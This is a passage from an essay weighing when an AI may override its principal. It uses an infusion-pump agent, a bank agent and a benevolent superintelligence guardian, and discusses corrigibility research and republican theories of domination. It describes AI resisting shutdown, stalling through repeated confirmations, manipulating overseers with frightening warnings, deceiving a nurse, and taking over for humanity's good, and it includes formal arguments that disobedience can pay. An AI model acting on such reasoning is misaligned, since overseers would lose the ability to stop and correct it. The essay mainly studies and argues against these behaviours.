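If the agent shuts down at once, it follows the man's words exactly but may do something he never asked for. He may not realise that the pump will stop as well. Perhaps he only wants to be rid of the agent because its alerts keep waking him.

The agent could instead warn him that the drug will stop and ask whether he wants that. It could also hand over safely by switching the pump to basic mode, checking that the drug is flowing, telling him and the nurse what it has done, and then shutting down. The shutdown he ordered would come a few seconds late, and he could still stop the drug himself. Or the agent could refuse to shut down and keep control of the pump because it predicts that he will be better off.

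Soft paternalism supports the warning and the handover. Like a warning about an unsafe bridge, they make sure the man knows the danger but leave the choice to him. If he replies to the warning that he wants the drug to stop too, he is refusing treatment, as Ms B did, and a soft paternalist would let him. If his replies make no sense, the emergency exception for people who cannot decide could justify keeping the drug running until the nurse arrives. Even then, the agent does not need to stay in charge, because the basic mode would keep the man alive.

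If the man only wants to be rid of the agent, a hard paternalist also has little reason to refuse the shutdown, since the basic mode protects the man nearly as well. Hard and soft paternalists disagree only if he understands that stopping the drug could kill him and still wants it stopped. The case for refusing therefore depends on the most contentious form of hard paternalism, which Dax Cowart's doctors needed to justify treating him against his will.

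### The power in a short delay

Asking for confirmation takes seconds, but it gives the agent some power over the man. The agent chooses how to describe the danger, how long to wait for an answer and how often to ask again. If every time he says yes it asks again whether he is sure, it has refused without admitting it.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI that is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected. If its goal is human welfare, it has no reason to kill anyone, but it still has a reason to make people less likely to use their veto, because that need not hurt them. The infusion agent could do this by giving an accurate but terrifying account of heart failure each time the man reached for the controls.

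Clark also argues that the temptation grows when few people hold the veto and many benefit from the AI's work. An AI that adds up everyone's welfare counts any harm to the veto-holders as a small part of the total. If one nurse can shut down such an AI while it treats forty patients, it would count deceiving the nurse as a harm to one person out of forty-one.

The delay can also injure the man. He may have given the order because he feels dreadful, possibly because a faulty sensor is making the agent give him too much of the drug. In that case every extra minute adds to the overdose, and he may be the only one who can tell that something is wrong.

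Someone other than the agent should therefore set the limits. The manufacturer could allow one warning, in fixed wording, and one minute to reply. A timer that the agent cannot reset would then switch the pump to basic mode and cut the agent off. If the man had fallen asleep, he would still get his drug. The stop button on the pump should work immediately, without going through the agent.

### Conscientious objection

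Suppose the man confirms that he wants the drug to stop. An agent trained to avoid harming people might object to stopping it, as Ms B's doctors objected to switching off her ventilator. Doctors are sometimes allowed to act on such objections. In Great Britain, for example, the Abortion Act 1967 lets them refuse to take part in an abortion unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury to her health.

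A doctor who objects in this way withdraws and leaves the patient free to find someone else. A doctor who hid the patient's referral letter or locked the clinic door would be obstructing the patient. The infusion agent can object without obstructing. It declines to stop the drug itself, switches the pump to basic mode, tells the man where the stop button is and shuts down. It has then taken no part in an act it thinks harmful, and he is still in control.

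This works only if someone other than the agent can carry out his decision. If he is paralysed, as Ms B was, and cannot reach the button, the agent's refusal leaves him on a drug he has rejected. The agent would then have to bring in the nurse, because the judge in Ms B's case required objecting doctors to find others who would act. Whether the agent is declining or overriding can therefore depend on whether anyone else is there to act.

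The agent cannot object to its own shutdown in this way, because staying on would defeat the order.

### When disobedience serves people better

There is nonetheless a mathematical case for disobedience. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a robot whose owner gives it a series of orders. The owner knows what she wants, but sometimes gives an order that does not serve it. The robot does not know what she wants and has to infer it from her orders. It can simply obey each order, or it can estimate her preferences from all the orders so far and do whatever the estimate favours. The researchers use two measures:

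obedience *O* = the probability that the robot does what she ordered

autonomy advantage Δ = E[value to her of what the robot does − value to her of what she ordered]

Here E means the average over all situations that might arise. A robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero, so it never does better than its owner's decisions. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot with a correct model never has a negative Δ, and that it obeys every order only if its owner is perfectly rational.

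The infusion pump shows why this is plausible. If the man has set the rate to about 5 every day for a year and types 50 one night, he has probably left out a decimal point. An agent that has learned from his earlier orders can recognise the slip, while one that simply obeys will give him ten times his usual dose.

But the proof assumes that the robot's model is right. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots models that left out things the owner cared about. These robots disobeyed too often, and Δ could fall below zero, meaning their owners would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. Including irrelevant things in the model was the safer mistake. Robots with those models obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

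Suppose the infusion agent considers only the man's blood pressure and pain. It scores continuing at 6 and stopping at −4, so it expects disobeying to leave him 10 better off. But the drug also makes him too sick to hold a conversation, and his daughter has just arrived from abroad. An hour of talking to her is worth 15 to him, which raises the value of stopping to 11. Disobeying would therefore leave him 5 worse off, and the agent couldn't discover this from a calculation that includes only blood pressure and pain.

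Repeating the order might not help the man. A robot of this kind follows an order only if some set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. If its model contains no reason why anyone would stop a heart drug, it will not obey, however many times he tells it to stop. He is like a patient whose doctor cannot describe what a voluntary refusal would look like.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing something. For its first ten orders or so, the robot obeys and works out how often its own method would have led it to follow an owner's first order. A robot with a suitable method and a good model should follow nearly all first orders. If the robot's method would have led it to follow fewer, it has probably missed something and should go on obeying. In simulations, this check helped robots with incomplete models and did not hurt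 the others' performance in the long run. The check is less reassuring for shutdown, because a model that correctly predicts how the man adjusts his dose may still leave out whatever would make him want to stop.

The model also leaves out much of what is at stake in a shutdown order. Most of the analysis treats each decision as independent of the next, so wrongly disobeying leads to only one bad result for the owner. But an agent that ignores a shutdown order keeps running and can ignore the next one too. The robot also cannot ask the owner a question, although asking would catch the missing decimal point as reliably as disobeying. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but think robots should err on the side of obedience until then.

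### What the AI knows and the principal does not

An AI that is unsure what its principal wants has a reason to let the principal decide, because the principal's decision is evidence of what they want. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reason is not always enough when the AI knows something the principal does not, even if the principal is perfectly rational and the AI wants exactly what the principal wants.

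In one of their examples, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. She and the AI each receive the score below if the code runs, and zero if it does not.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
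|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The AI can run the code, shut itself down, or wait and let her decide. If it always waits, she should let it continue when she has version 2.0 and stop it when she has version 1.0, because running unknown code on version 1.0 would score −1 on average. Their average score is then (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code, which averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI acts alone with the older code because she would often stop it needlessly and the worst outcome is only a failed deletion.

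This is the best formal argument for an infusion agent to keep running despite a shutdown order. The agent has information about how quickly the drug wears off. The man may not have it, and without it he might shut the agent down when he otherwise wouldn't.

However, the woman's problem disappears if the AI can tell her which code it has. She then runs only code that suits her computer, and the average rises to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than anything the AI can achieve by acting alone. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best strategies. For the man with the pump, the relevant fact fits into one sentence, so the agent should tell him and let him choose.

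Partial communication is less reliable at making the AI wait. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the AI one more possible message changes its best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Giving the human more information can also make the AI ask less often. In a variant of the file example, the woman at first sees only the first digit of her version number, and the AI always waits. When she can see the whole number, the best strategy has the AI run one kind of code without asking, and the average score rises from 1 to 4/3. A pump that can display only a few alarm codes might therefore have more reason to act alone than a pump that can display none.

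The scores also omit any value the human places on being asked. In the first example the AI acts alone half the time. If the woman resents this enough to lower the score by 1.5 points each time, the average falls from 1.75 to 1, and acting alone is no better than always waiting. Garber and colleagues warn that the score may not capture everything the human wants. They also assume that the game lasts one round and that consulting the human doesn't lower the score. Consulting a man who is asleep or having an overdose would lower it, which is a reason to have a nurse on call and a pump that is safe without the agent.

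### Vigilance in place of capacity

Carey and Everitt ask what would guarantee that a person benefits from an AI they can shut down. They call their answer "shutdown instructability". Let *H* = 0 mean that the human asks for a shutdown and *S* = 0 that the AI shuts down. Let *U* be how well things turn out for the human, *U*₀ how well they would turn out if the AI shut down, and *I* what the human knows. Zero is a neutral outcome. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

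- Obedience: P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. The agent certainly shuts down if the human asks, whatever led to the request.
- Vigilance: if E[*U* | *I*] < E[*U*₀ | *I*], then *H* = 0. The human asks for a shutdown whenever, on what they know, letting the agent continue would be worse for them. The agent must behave in a way that ensures this.
- Caution: E[*U*₀] ≥ 0. Shutting down does not leave the human worse off than the neutral level, on average.

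Together, these conditions imply that the agent benefits the human, or at least does no harm, on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and the obedient agent does. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Therefore E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*₀] ≥ 0.

Without the third condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a vigilant person would have no reason to switch it off if doing so would be a disaster. A pump with no basic mode puts its user in this position, so the dilemma at two in the morning would begin when someone installed the pump. Carey and Everitt accept that abruptly switching off a complicated system, such as an electricity network, can be dangerous. Ideally, they write, a system that shuts down would "responsibly return control back to the user". By that definition, an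 agent that hands the pump over safely is obeying the order.

Vigilance plays the same role here as capacity does in medicine, because each makes it reasonable to rely on a person's decision. But assessing capacity is meant to identify patients who refuse something beneficial without being able to weigh it, while a lack of vigilance means failing to stop something harmful. Someone who asks for a shutdown every time is perfectly vigilant, so the man's order cannot be evidence that he lacks vigilance. Doctors, by contrast, have often treated a refusal as evidence of incapacity.

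A patient who lacks capacity also loses the final say, but a person who lacks vigilance keeps it, because obedience covers every request, including foolish ones. Carey and Everitt deal with foolish requests through caution, which means making shutdown safe, whereas doctors deal with foolish refusals by assessing whose refusals count. Caution suits machines better because engineers can often make a pump safe to stop, but doctors cannot make untreated gangrene safe.

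The man cannot stay vigilant while he sleeps, so a nurse or an independent alarm would have to watch for a rising dose at night. Carey and Everitt concede that constant supervision may be impractical, and consider an alternative they call "shutdown alignment", in which an agent stops whenever stopping would be better for the human, whether or not anyone has told it to. Such an agent resembles a guardian with excellent judgement. It can manipulate the human and then do the opposite of what they order, and still leave them better off. But if the man came to care mainly about being obeyed, the agent could keep ignoring his order to stop, whereas an obedient one would stop.

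Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that an agent can have either corrigibility or net human benefit without the other. In the pump example, an agent that stops the drug as soon as it is ordered to is corrigible, though the man may die, while an agent that disables its off switch and keeps him alive may benefit him but is not corrigible. We therefore cannot infer from a good outcome or a kind motive that an agent remains under control, or from its obedience that it is safe to use.

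Nayebi proposes to secure both by giving an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises

α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅

where *U*₁ to *U*₅ measure success at the five goals and the weights α₁ to α₅ get smaller. The task score cannot exceed a fixed limit, and the weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. However steady the agent could keep the man's blood pressure, it would still wait for his decision. An ordinary agent that weighed the two against each other would disobey once it expected enough benefit.

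The proof that this design also benefits the human again assumes a vigilant overseer and a safe shutdown. In both papers, "safe" means safe on average. Stopping a pump could meet that condition because it is harmless on most nights, yet still kill the man tonight. Engineers would therefore need a stricter standard for medical devices than the theorems require.

### Thorstad on resisting shutdown

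In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that agents should respond in the same way to every shutdown request, and finds it unclear that resisting shutdown is undesirable in every task. Thorstad does not specify when an AI should resist. The paper's main purpose is to question arguments that AI could cause human extinction because nobody would be able to switch it off.

The infusion case gives the first point some support, since nobody would want a pump to stop within a second of any message containing the words "shut down". But someone has to decide when the agent need not obey immediately. If the manufacturer decides in advance that the agent may take one minute to warn and hand over, the man can find out about the exception before he uses the pump. If the agent decides at two in the morning, it is judging whether its own disobedience is justified, and he will learn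 about the exception only when his order fails.

Thorstad also argues for obedience. Thornley proved that agents satisfying certain conditions will often try to prevent a shutdown when they expect to achieve more by running. Thorstad replies that the proof leaves out the request itself. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting off the pavement may still drop it when told to. An agent that receives a shutdown request also learns that someone thinks it is doing harm, which should make it less confident that carrying on is a good idea. In experiments that Thorstad discusses, some AI models kept working after a shutdown notice, although clearer instructions usually reduced or ended this.

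How much the agent should learn from the man's order depends on what else it believes about him. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each night that the pump is harming him, and that he would order a shutdown on 80 per cent of nights when it is and 2 per cent of nights when it is not. His order then raises the chance that the pump is harming him to about 29 per cent (0.008/0.0278), which is a strong reason to stop and let a nurse check. But if the agent thinks he is so confused that he would give the order on 20 per cent of nights when the pump is harmless, the chance rises to only about 4 per cent. An agent that underestimates its principal will therefore give his order too little weight, even when the pump is harming him. Thorstad's reply works for agents that take people's requests seriously, but the paternalistic agent believes it does not have to.

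Thorstad also complains that some methods of preventing resistance impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make AI less useful. One method trains agents to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. Suppose the infusion agent's battery will last two hours unless it asks someone to plug it in, and the man needs the drug for five. An agent trained to be completely neutral would ask only half the time. That would make it less useful, but the basic mode greatly reduces this problem because the man's treatment no longer depends on the agent preferring to stay on.

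### Harms on deference as the only goal

The AI researcher Max Harms takes the opposite position. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose only fundamental goal is to empower their principals to guide, correct and control them. Such a system would value its own survival only as a means to that goal, and a shutdown command would immediately override its interest in surviving. In the recorded *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms describes the ability to shut an AI down as only one result of corrigibility, since an AI with a working off switch might still manipulate the person who controls it.

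Potham and Harms want the agent to ask for advice before it does anything irreversible, so this is not the same as instant, literal obedience. In one of their examples, the agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because its principal can easily warm the food later but cannot unspoil it, and then tells the principal what it has done. In another, the principal tells the agent to throw away everything in the pantry. The agent should not give the tins to a food bank instead, however sensible that seems.

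In the pump case, the first example supports leaving the drug running in basic mode and telling the man, who can stop it whenever he likes. The second rules out promising to stop the drug but secretly reducing it over several hours instead. If he confirms that he wants the drug to stop, the agent stops it. So far, Harms's position and soft paternalism recommend the same conduct.

If the man is delirious, a soft paternalist would keep the drug running until someone could find out what he wants, but an agent that defers unconditionally would warn him and stop once he gave a confused yes. Potham and Harms could reply that a dead man cannot correct anything, so an agent that aims to empower him should keep him alive. But that reply gives the agent a reason to disobey its principal to preserve his power, even if he is clear-headed and wants to die. The proposal is safer if the agent puts deference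 first and never uses empowerment to justify disobeying an order.

An agent whose only goal is deference also cannot conscientiously object. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the principal orders a pamphlet that denies the Holocaust, and they count the agent's refusal as a failure of corrigibility. They do want separate technical limits to block some harmful actions whatever the principal commands. But an agent can refuse to write a pamphlet and still shut down when told to, so it doesn't have to give up every objection for its off switch to work.

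The hospital could solve the problem of delirium by making itself the principal and instructing the agent to call a nurse whenever a patient seems confused. Potham and Harms allow for a principal that tells the agent how to treat other people. The agent would then defer perfectly to the hospital, and the man in the bed would be one of those other people. It would ignore his orders if the hospital told it to. He would need the protection that HL lacked, someone outside the hospital who could question its decision and make it stop.

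## A benevolent superintelligence as guardian of humanity

Most objections to AI override so far depend on the AI being wrong about its principal's state of mind, her values or what will happen to her. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking, might not make such mistakes. Suppose one exists and sincerely wants what is good for people. It correctly predicts that a storm will destroy an island village within ten years. The residents, all adults, understand the danger and want to stay. If it is wrong for the system to move them to the mainland for their own good, the reason can't be that the system has made a mistake about them or the storm.

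### Krook's conservatorship over the human race

Joshua Krook imagines a similar system in *When Autonomy Breaks*. It is an artificial general intelligence that acts in humanity's best interests and places everyone under a conservatorship. Krook's argument has four premises:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and no reward could make up for losing their autonomy.
2. AI is improving exponentially and will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
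3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it seems illogical to decide for themselves and get worse results.
4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will prefer their judgement and resist human decision-making.

Krook illustrates the third premise with driverless cars. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the weather is bad. But a person who hands decisions to an AI and can take them back has an assistant rather than a conservator, because a ward cannot simply dismiss a guardian.

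Krook thinks people would struggle to take decision-making back from AI because they would have lost the skill. His evidence includes a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. He calls the decline of autonomy "irrevocable" early in the paper, but later says only that relearning "may take a long time". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because people who report thinking less about a task may still be able to do it. Krook also cites the thirteen years Britney Spears took to escape her conservatorship, but a court order, rather than a loss of skill, kept her in it.

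Krook says the AI would be "entirely justified" in taking over because people would make worse decisions. This is in tension with his premise that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, since that would rule out better decisions as compensation too. Krook ends by urging people not to give up their autonomy, so he seems more committed to that premise than to the claim that the takeover would be justified. But anyone defending the AI guardian needs the claim about justification.

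### Being outperformed and being unable to decide

A judge who is considering a guardian does not ask whether somebody else would decide better. The judge asks whether the person can understand and weigh the decision well enough to make it. Let *h* be the person's ability to make a particular decision, *t* the minimum the law requires and *a* the AI's ability. Then

the person has capacity if *h* ≥ *t*

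the AI decides better if *a* > *h*

An AI's ability, however great, doesn't affect whether a person's own ability meets the threshold for capacity. If being outperformed were enough to remove capacity, a woman might lose the capacity to manage her mortgage because a company had released a better model, even though her own abilities hadn't changed. Everyone except the best decision-maker in the world would also have needed a guardian long before AI existed.

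A defender of the AI guardian could reply that *t* should rise as *a* does. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, which compares paternalism with political rule by the wise, gives this reply some support. It argues that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge, but that taking charge may be justified if one party's competence is low enough and the other would do enough better. What counts as low enough might depend on who else is available. Children stranded without adults would have to run their own affairs, and we don't let them do so at home partly because adults do it far better.

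But children also often can't understand what they are choosing, however carefully an adult explains it, while the villagers can. If the threshold for capacity rose with every improvement in AI, soon nobody would meet it, so capacity would no longer protect anyone's choices.

The defender has a stronger argument when no human can understand the decision. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from people, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that human minds could not follow even with full access to it. Even if the storm forecast depends on reasoning of the second kind, the villagers can still understand the information relevant to their choice. Patients can consent to surgery without following the biochemistry, but they need to know what is likely to happen with and without the operation. To decide what to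 do, the villagers likewise need to know that the storm will probably destroy their homes and whether the system's earlier forecasts came true.

Some choices may have consequences that nobody can describe in terms people understand. People might sensibly ask a superintelligence to make those choices for them, but its authority would then come from their request.

Rost also draws on the philosopher David Estlund's point that being an expert does not make someone the boss. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending when sentencing, but it required warnings about the algorithm's limitations and did not allow the score to determine the sentence. A superintelligence could advise the villagers in the same way, and its advice would be just as accurate if they were free to reject it.

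### Pettit on domination

These arguments show that superior judgement does not give the AI the usual legal ground for guardianship. Philip Pettit is a leading theorist of republicanism, a tradition going back to ancient Rome that understands freedom as having no master. His work suggests that the AI's power would be objectionable even if the AI never used it.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that a person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it or making a credible threat. The classic example is a slave whose master lets him do as he likes, but who is still unfree because he acts with his master's permission. Pettit also describes an employer who could fire someone for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election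 time. Domination is most serious when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs and choosing where to live.

A ward with a kind guardian and no way to appeal is in a similar position. The guardian may grant every request, but the ward still has to hope that the guardian will.

Pettit separates two reasons to worry about a powerful agent. It might interfere with people, and they are under its power even if it never does. Interference becomes less likely as the agent proves trustworthy, but people remain under its power. A perfectly benevolent superintelligence would therefore remove the first worry, at least about harmful interference, but not the second.

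Unused power can also change how people behave. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, notes that a slave will probably adjust his actions to suit his master because he expects the master to step in otherwise. If the villagers knew that the system would remove any house built too near the shore, they would stop building there, and it would never have to remove one.

Pettit discusses a rival account by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more serious complaint is about being ranked beneath another person. On this view, the stronger party's attitude matters a great deal. Pettit's example is Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were entirely well disposed towards Nora and regretted the power the law gave him over her, Kolodny's complaint would disappear, but Pettit's would remain until the law changed. Kolodny also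 holds that people can be ranked beneath only other individual human beings, so on his account an AI presumably could not subordinate anyone.

The case against a benevolent AI guardian is therefore much weaker if Kolodny is right. But Pettit's reading of the marriage is more convincing, because a wife whose husband could legally stop her from working has a reasonable complaint about the law, even if she is sure he never will.

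### Sparrow's argument and Luck's reply

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's earlier work to superintelligence. He begins with a remark that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if people are lucky, computers might keep them as pets. His argument can be put in two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, which means without being answerable to them.
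2. A superintelligence would have that power, however friendly it was, because people could not stop it.
3. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and make them unfree.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect has a strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

The second premise is hardest to defend if engineers could guarantee that the system would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He replies that the system could still harm people *if* it wanted to, so they would depend on its wishes. In his view, people would be free only if the system could not act against their interests, and he doubts anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence.

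Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, responds by replacing the AI with God. People could not overthrow an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God, or meet that God as an equal. If Sparrow's argument works, people should not want God to exist. Luck thinks that anyone who would welcome God's existence must reject one of Sparrow's premises, and suggests rejecting the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible. Luck proposes that they should instead want to be "optimally free", or as free as they can be under a power that interferes only when interfering is right.

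Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, luxury corrupts humanity, which decides to attack alien civilisations before they can become a threat. In the first, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the superintelligence can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates people in it.

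The comparison with God persuades only people who would welcome God's existence, and some republicans may readily accept that they would not. It also leaves out that somebody has to build a superintelligence, and whoever does so puts everyone else under its power, usually without asking them. God in Luck's argument is good by definition, but people would have to judge an AI's goodness from evidence that the AI could influence. The island system is benevolent, but the villagers cannot be certain of that.

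The alien example is about preventing harm to others, so it does not support paternalism. The villagers threaten nobody. A power to prevent atrocities also does not have to be arbitrary, since police officers can stop a murder and still answer to courts. Luck could reply that in this story all of humanity wants the war, so human courts would stop the AI rather than the attack. That is a real drawback of keeping AI under human control. But an AI that could defeat a united humanity could do so even when humanity was right, and people would have only the AI's judgement to protect them.

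Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of care and intimacy. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. This is a fair objection to an absolute ban on domination, but it gives no reason to let an AI override adults who understand what they are choosing. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

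### Courts, votes and an off switch

A state interferes with people constantly, but Pettit thinks it need not dominate them if they jointly control it. He identifies three powers that a state must not have. The last column of the table shows how his remedies might apply to a superintelligence.

| Power | Check on a state | Possible check on a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people under its rule | A right to leave | Places and services that it does not run |
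| Singling people out | General laws and independent judges | Rules it did not write, and courts that can reverse its decisions |
| Choosing the laws as it likes | Elections, protest and legal challenge | Binding votes, including a vote to end its role |

Under Pettit's test, such checks are adequate if people can reasonably put decisions that go against them down to bad luck. If the state is building a prison near someone's home, that person should have reason to think that a fair system would have produced the same result without any ill will towards them. The villagers could think this about an evacuation if they had helped to elect the legislature that ordered it and a court had heard their objections, but not if the superintelligence had decided alone.

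The checks must also bind the superintelligence whether or not it agrees with them. Rost discusses the Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who took full power in 458 BC to deal with an emergency and resigned sixteen days later, after resolving it. In Rost's view, the office worked because a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans and would have faced consequences for staying on. If a superintelligence gave up power only because it was virtuous, people would still depend on its virtue.

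Rost doubts that ordinary checks would work on something so much more capable than people. Legislators can control a central bank because their own economists can tell whether it is meeting its inflation target, and because they can question and replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. They would all fail together with a superintelligence, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what it does. Rost concludes that the problem of domination calls for new theory rather than better institutions, because Pettit's account assumes that people can tell when a decision is arbitrary.

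This argument is persuasive for complicated policy decisions, but less so for paternalistic ones. A judge hearing the villagers' case would need to find out whether they understood the danger and had chosen to stay, which doesn't require predicting storms better than the AI. In Ms B's case, the judge did not need to know more medicine than the doctors to decide that she could refuse the ventilator. It would be harder to make a superintelligence obey a court's ruling.

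An off switch could enforce it, if the switch worked. Rost describes a corrigible superintelligence as one that accepts constraints it could overcome. Rost considers that it might value accepting them, or that its design might make escape impossible. It might also be too weak to escape, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. Only an inescapable design would fully answer Pettit's objection, and Rost notes that nobody has demonstrated one for a system of this ability. People would be much better off under a superintelligence that merely chose to accept shutdown than under one that refused, because their order to stop would take effect. But they would still depend on its choice, so some domination would remain.

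It also matters who controls the off switch. If one company did, and the system obeyed that company to avoid being switched off, the company could dominate everyone else. Kolodny similarly objects to Pettit that any group strong enough to control the state could also use it against individuals. Pettit replies that people can be organised to do one thing together without being able to do another. Drivers who follow the rules of the road can jointly avoid collisions but have no joint plan for attacking cyclists. By analogy, several independent bodies could each have the power to stop the superintelligence without being able to direct it. A body could still threaten to stop it to get its way, so the rules would have to limit when each body could stop it.

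Even a reliable off switch is little use if people depend on the superintelligence to survive. If it ran the hospitals and the food supply, and nobody else remembered how to run them, shutting it down could kill millions of people. Krook's worry about lost skills is most serious here. People would need to keep enough doctors, engineers and farmers in practice to manage without the system, even though it did their jobs better.

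Suppose two systems give the villagers the same accurate forecast. One offers to move them and stops when they tell it to, and the other moves them anyway. The second may save more lives, but only the first leaves the villagers in charge of where they live. For a republican, accepting shutdown is therefore part of what makes an AI's help acceptable, even if the AI never makes a mistake. Sparrow allows that people might have reason to agree to become an AI's pets, and preventing extinction might be such a reason. But a reason for the villagers to agree doesn't justify moving them after they have refused.

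## How an AI's position differs from a doctor's or a guardian's

The system that moved the villagers never misjudged them or the storm. Real AI agents make mistakes, as doctors and guardians do, so it is fairer to compare them with people who also made mistakes. The table answers the five questions from the opening section for four human cases and for the AI agent negotiating with the bank, assuming the agent ignores the woman's order to shut down.

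| | Who found the person unable to decide? | Where did the power come from? | On what evidence? | Who could review it? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dax Cowart's doctors | Nobody; two psychiatrists found him able | His mother's consent | Their own forecast of his recovery | A court, but staff controlled his access to a telephone | He could leave in the end, but had already suffered the pain |
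| Ms B's hospital | Two psychiatrists, who had first found her able; after August 2001, nobody | Nowhere, once she had capacity | Mainly the fact that she refused | The High Court, once she sued | Yes, after a year's wait |
| HL's hospital | Its own staff, and nobody disagreed | The doctrine of necessity | Its own clinical assessment | A court, but only to ask whether the doctors were unreasonable | He went home after four and a half months |
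| A guardian under the uniform act | A judge | A court order | Clear and convincing proof of need | The court, every year and after any well-founded complaint | The court can end the guardianship, but cannot reverse a death |
| The bank agent | The agent | The woman it overrules | Typed messages and its own forecast | Perhaps nobody but her | Only if she can still stop it |

The agent's answers are closest to those for HL's hospital, but the hospital at least had a legal doctrine behind it.

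### Power that comes from the person overruled

HL's doctors got their power from the doctrine of necessity, and a guardian gets it from a court order. Neither power depends on the patient or ward, so it can continue despite that person's objection. The bank agent's power comes from the woman, so her order to shut down withdraws it.

In England and Wales, people can use a lasting power of attorney to give someone authority that continues after they lose capacity. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an independent person must certify that the donor understands the document and is not being pressured to sign it. The attorney cannot use it until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. The attorney must be an adult or, for property, a trust corporation, so software cannot be appointed. The woman could appoint her brother, and he could use the agent to deal with the bank. He would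 then decide whether the talks continued, and the agent would have to stop when he told it to.

An instruction from the agent's developer would not by itself justify overriding the woman. The developer is also one of the agent's principals, and could tell it to finish any negotiation it starts, whatever the user says later. The agent would then be obeying one principal by overriding another, but the developer's power over the woman would still need a justification. A clause in the terms of service is a poor one. A hospital cannot gain the right to operate on patients who refuse by printing a clause in its admission form, because patients can withdraw their consent at any time before the operation.

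### A machine with permission to take the controls

Some machines are allowed to take over from their operators. In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control only when a crash is moments away, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. It then rolls the wings level, raises the nose and returns control to the pilot.

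In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By 2021 the Air Force had credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

The engineers gave the system three aims, in order of priority: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent crashes. Test pilots flew at mountains to check that it pulled up in time, and flew low on purpose to check that it didn't intervene unnecessarily. Pilots can switch it off or take back control during a pull-up.

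The system never has to judge anyone's state of mind. Hardly any pilot who is a second or two from the ground wants to hit it, so nearly all of the system's interventions help. But if an AI agent resists every shutdown order it thinks harmful, most of the orders it resists may be ones that people meant to give. The Air Force also owns the aircraft, commands the pilots and tells them about the system before they fly. It installs the system both to protect pilots and because crashes destroy expensive aircraft and can kill people on the ground.

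The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is a good precedent for a machine that steps in when its operator has stopped responding, but not for one that overrides an order, because a conscious pilot who insists on keeping control will keep it.

Permission in advance is not enough by itself. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor reading indicated a possible stall. Regulators had approved the aircraft, but the software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly while two crews struggled to pull up. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

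### What outsiders examine at AI companies

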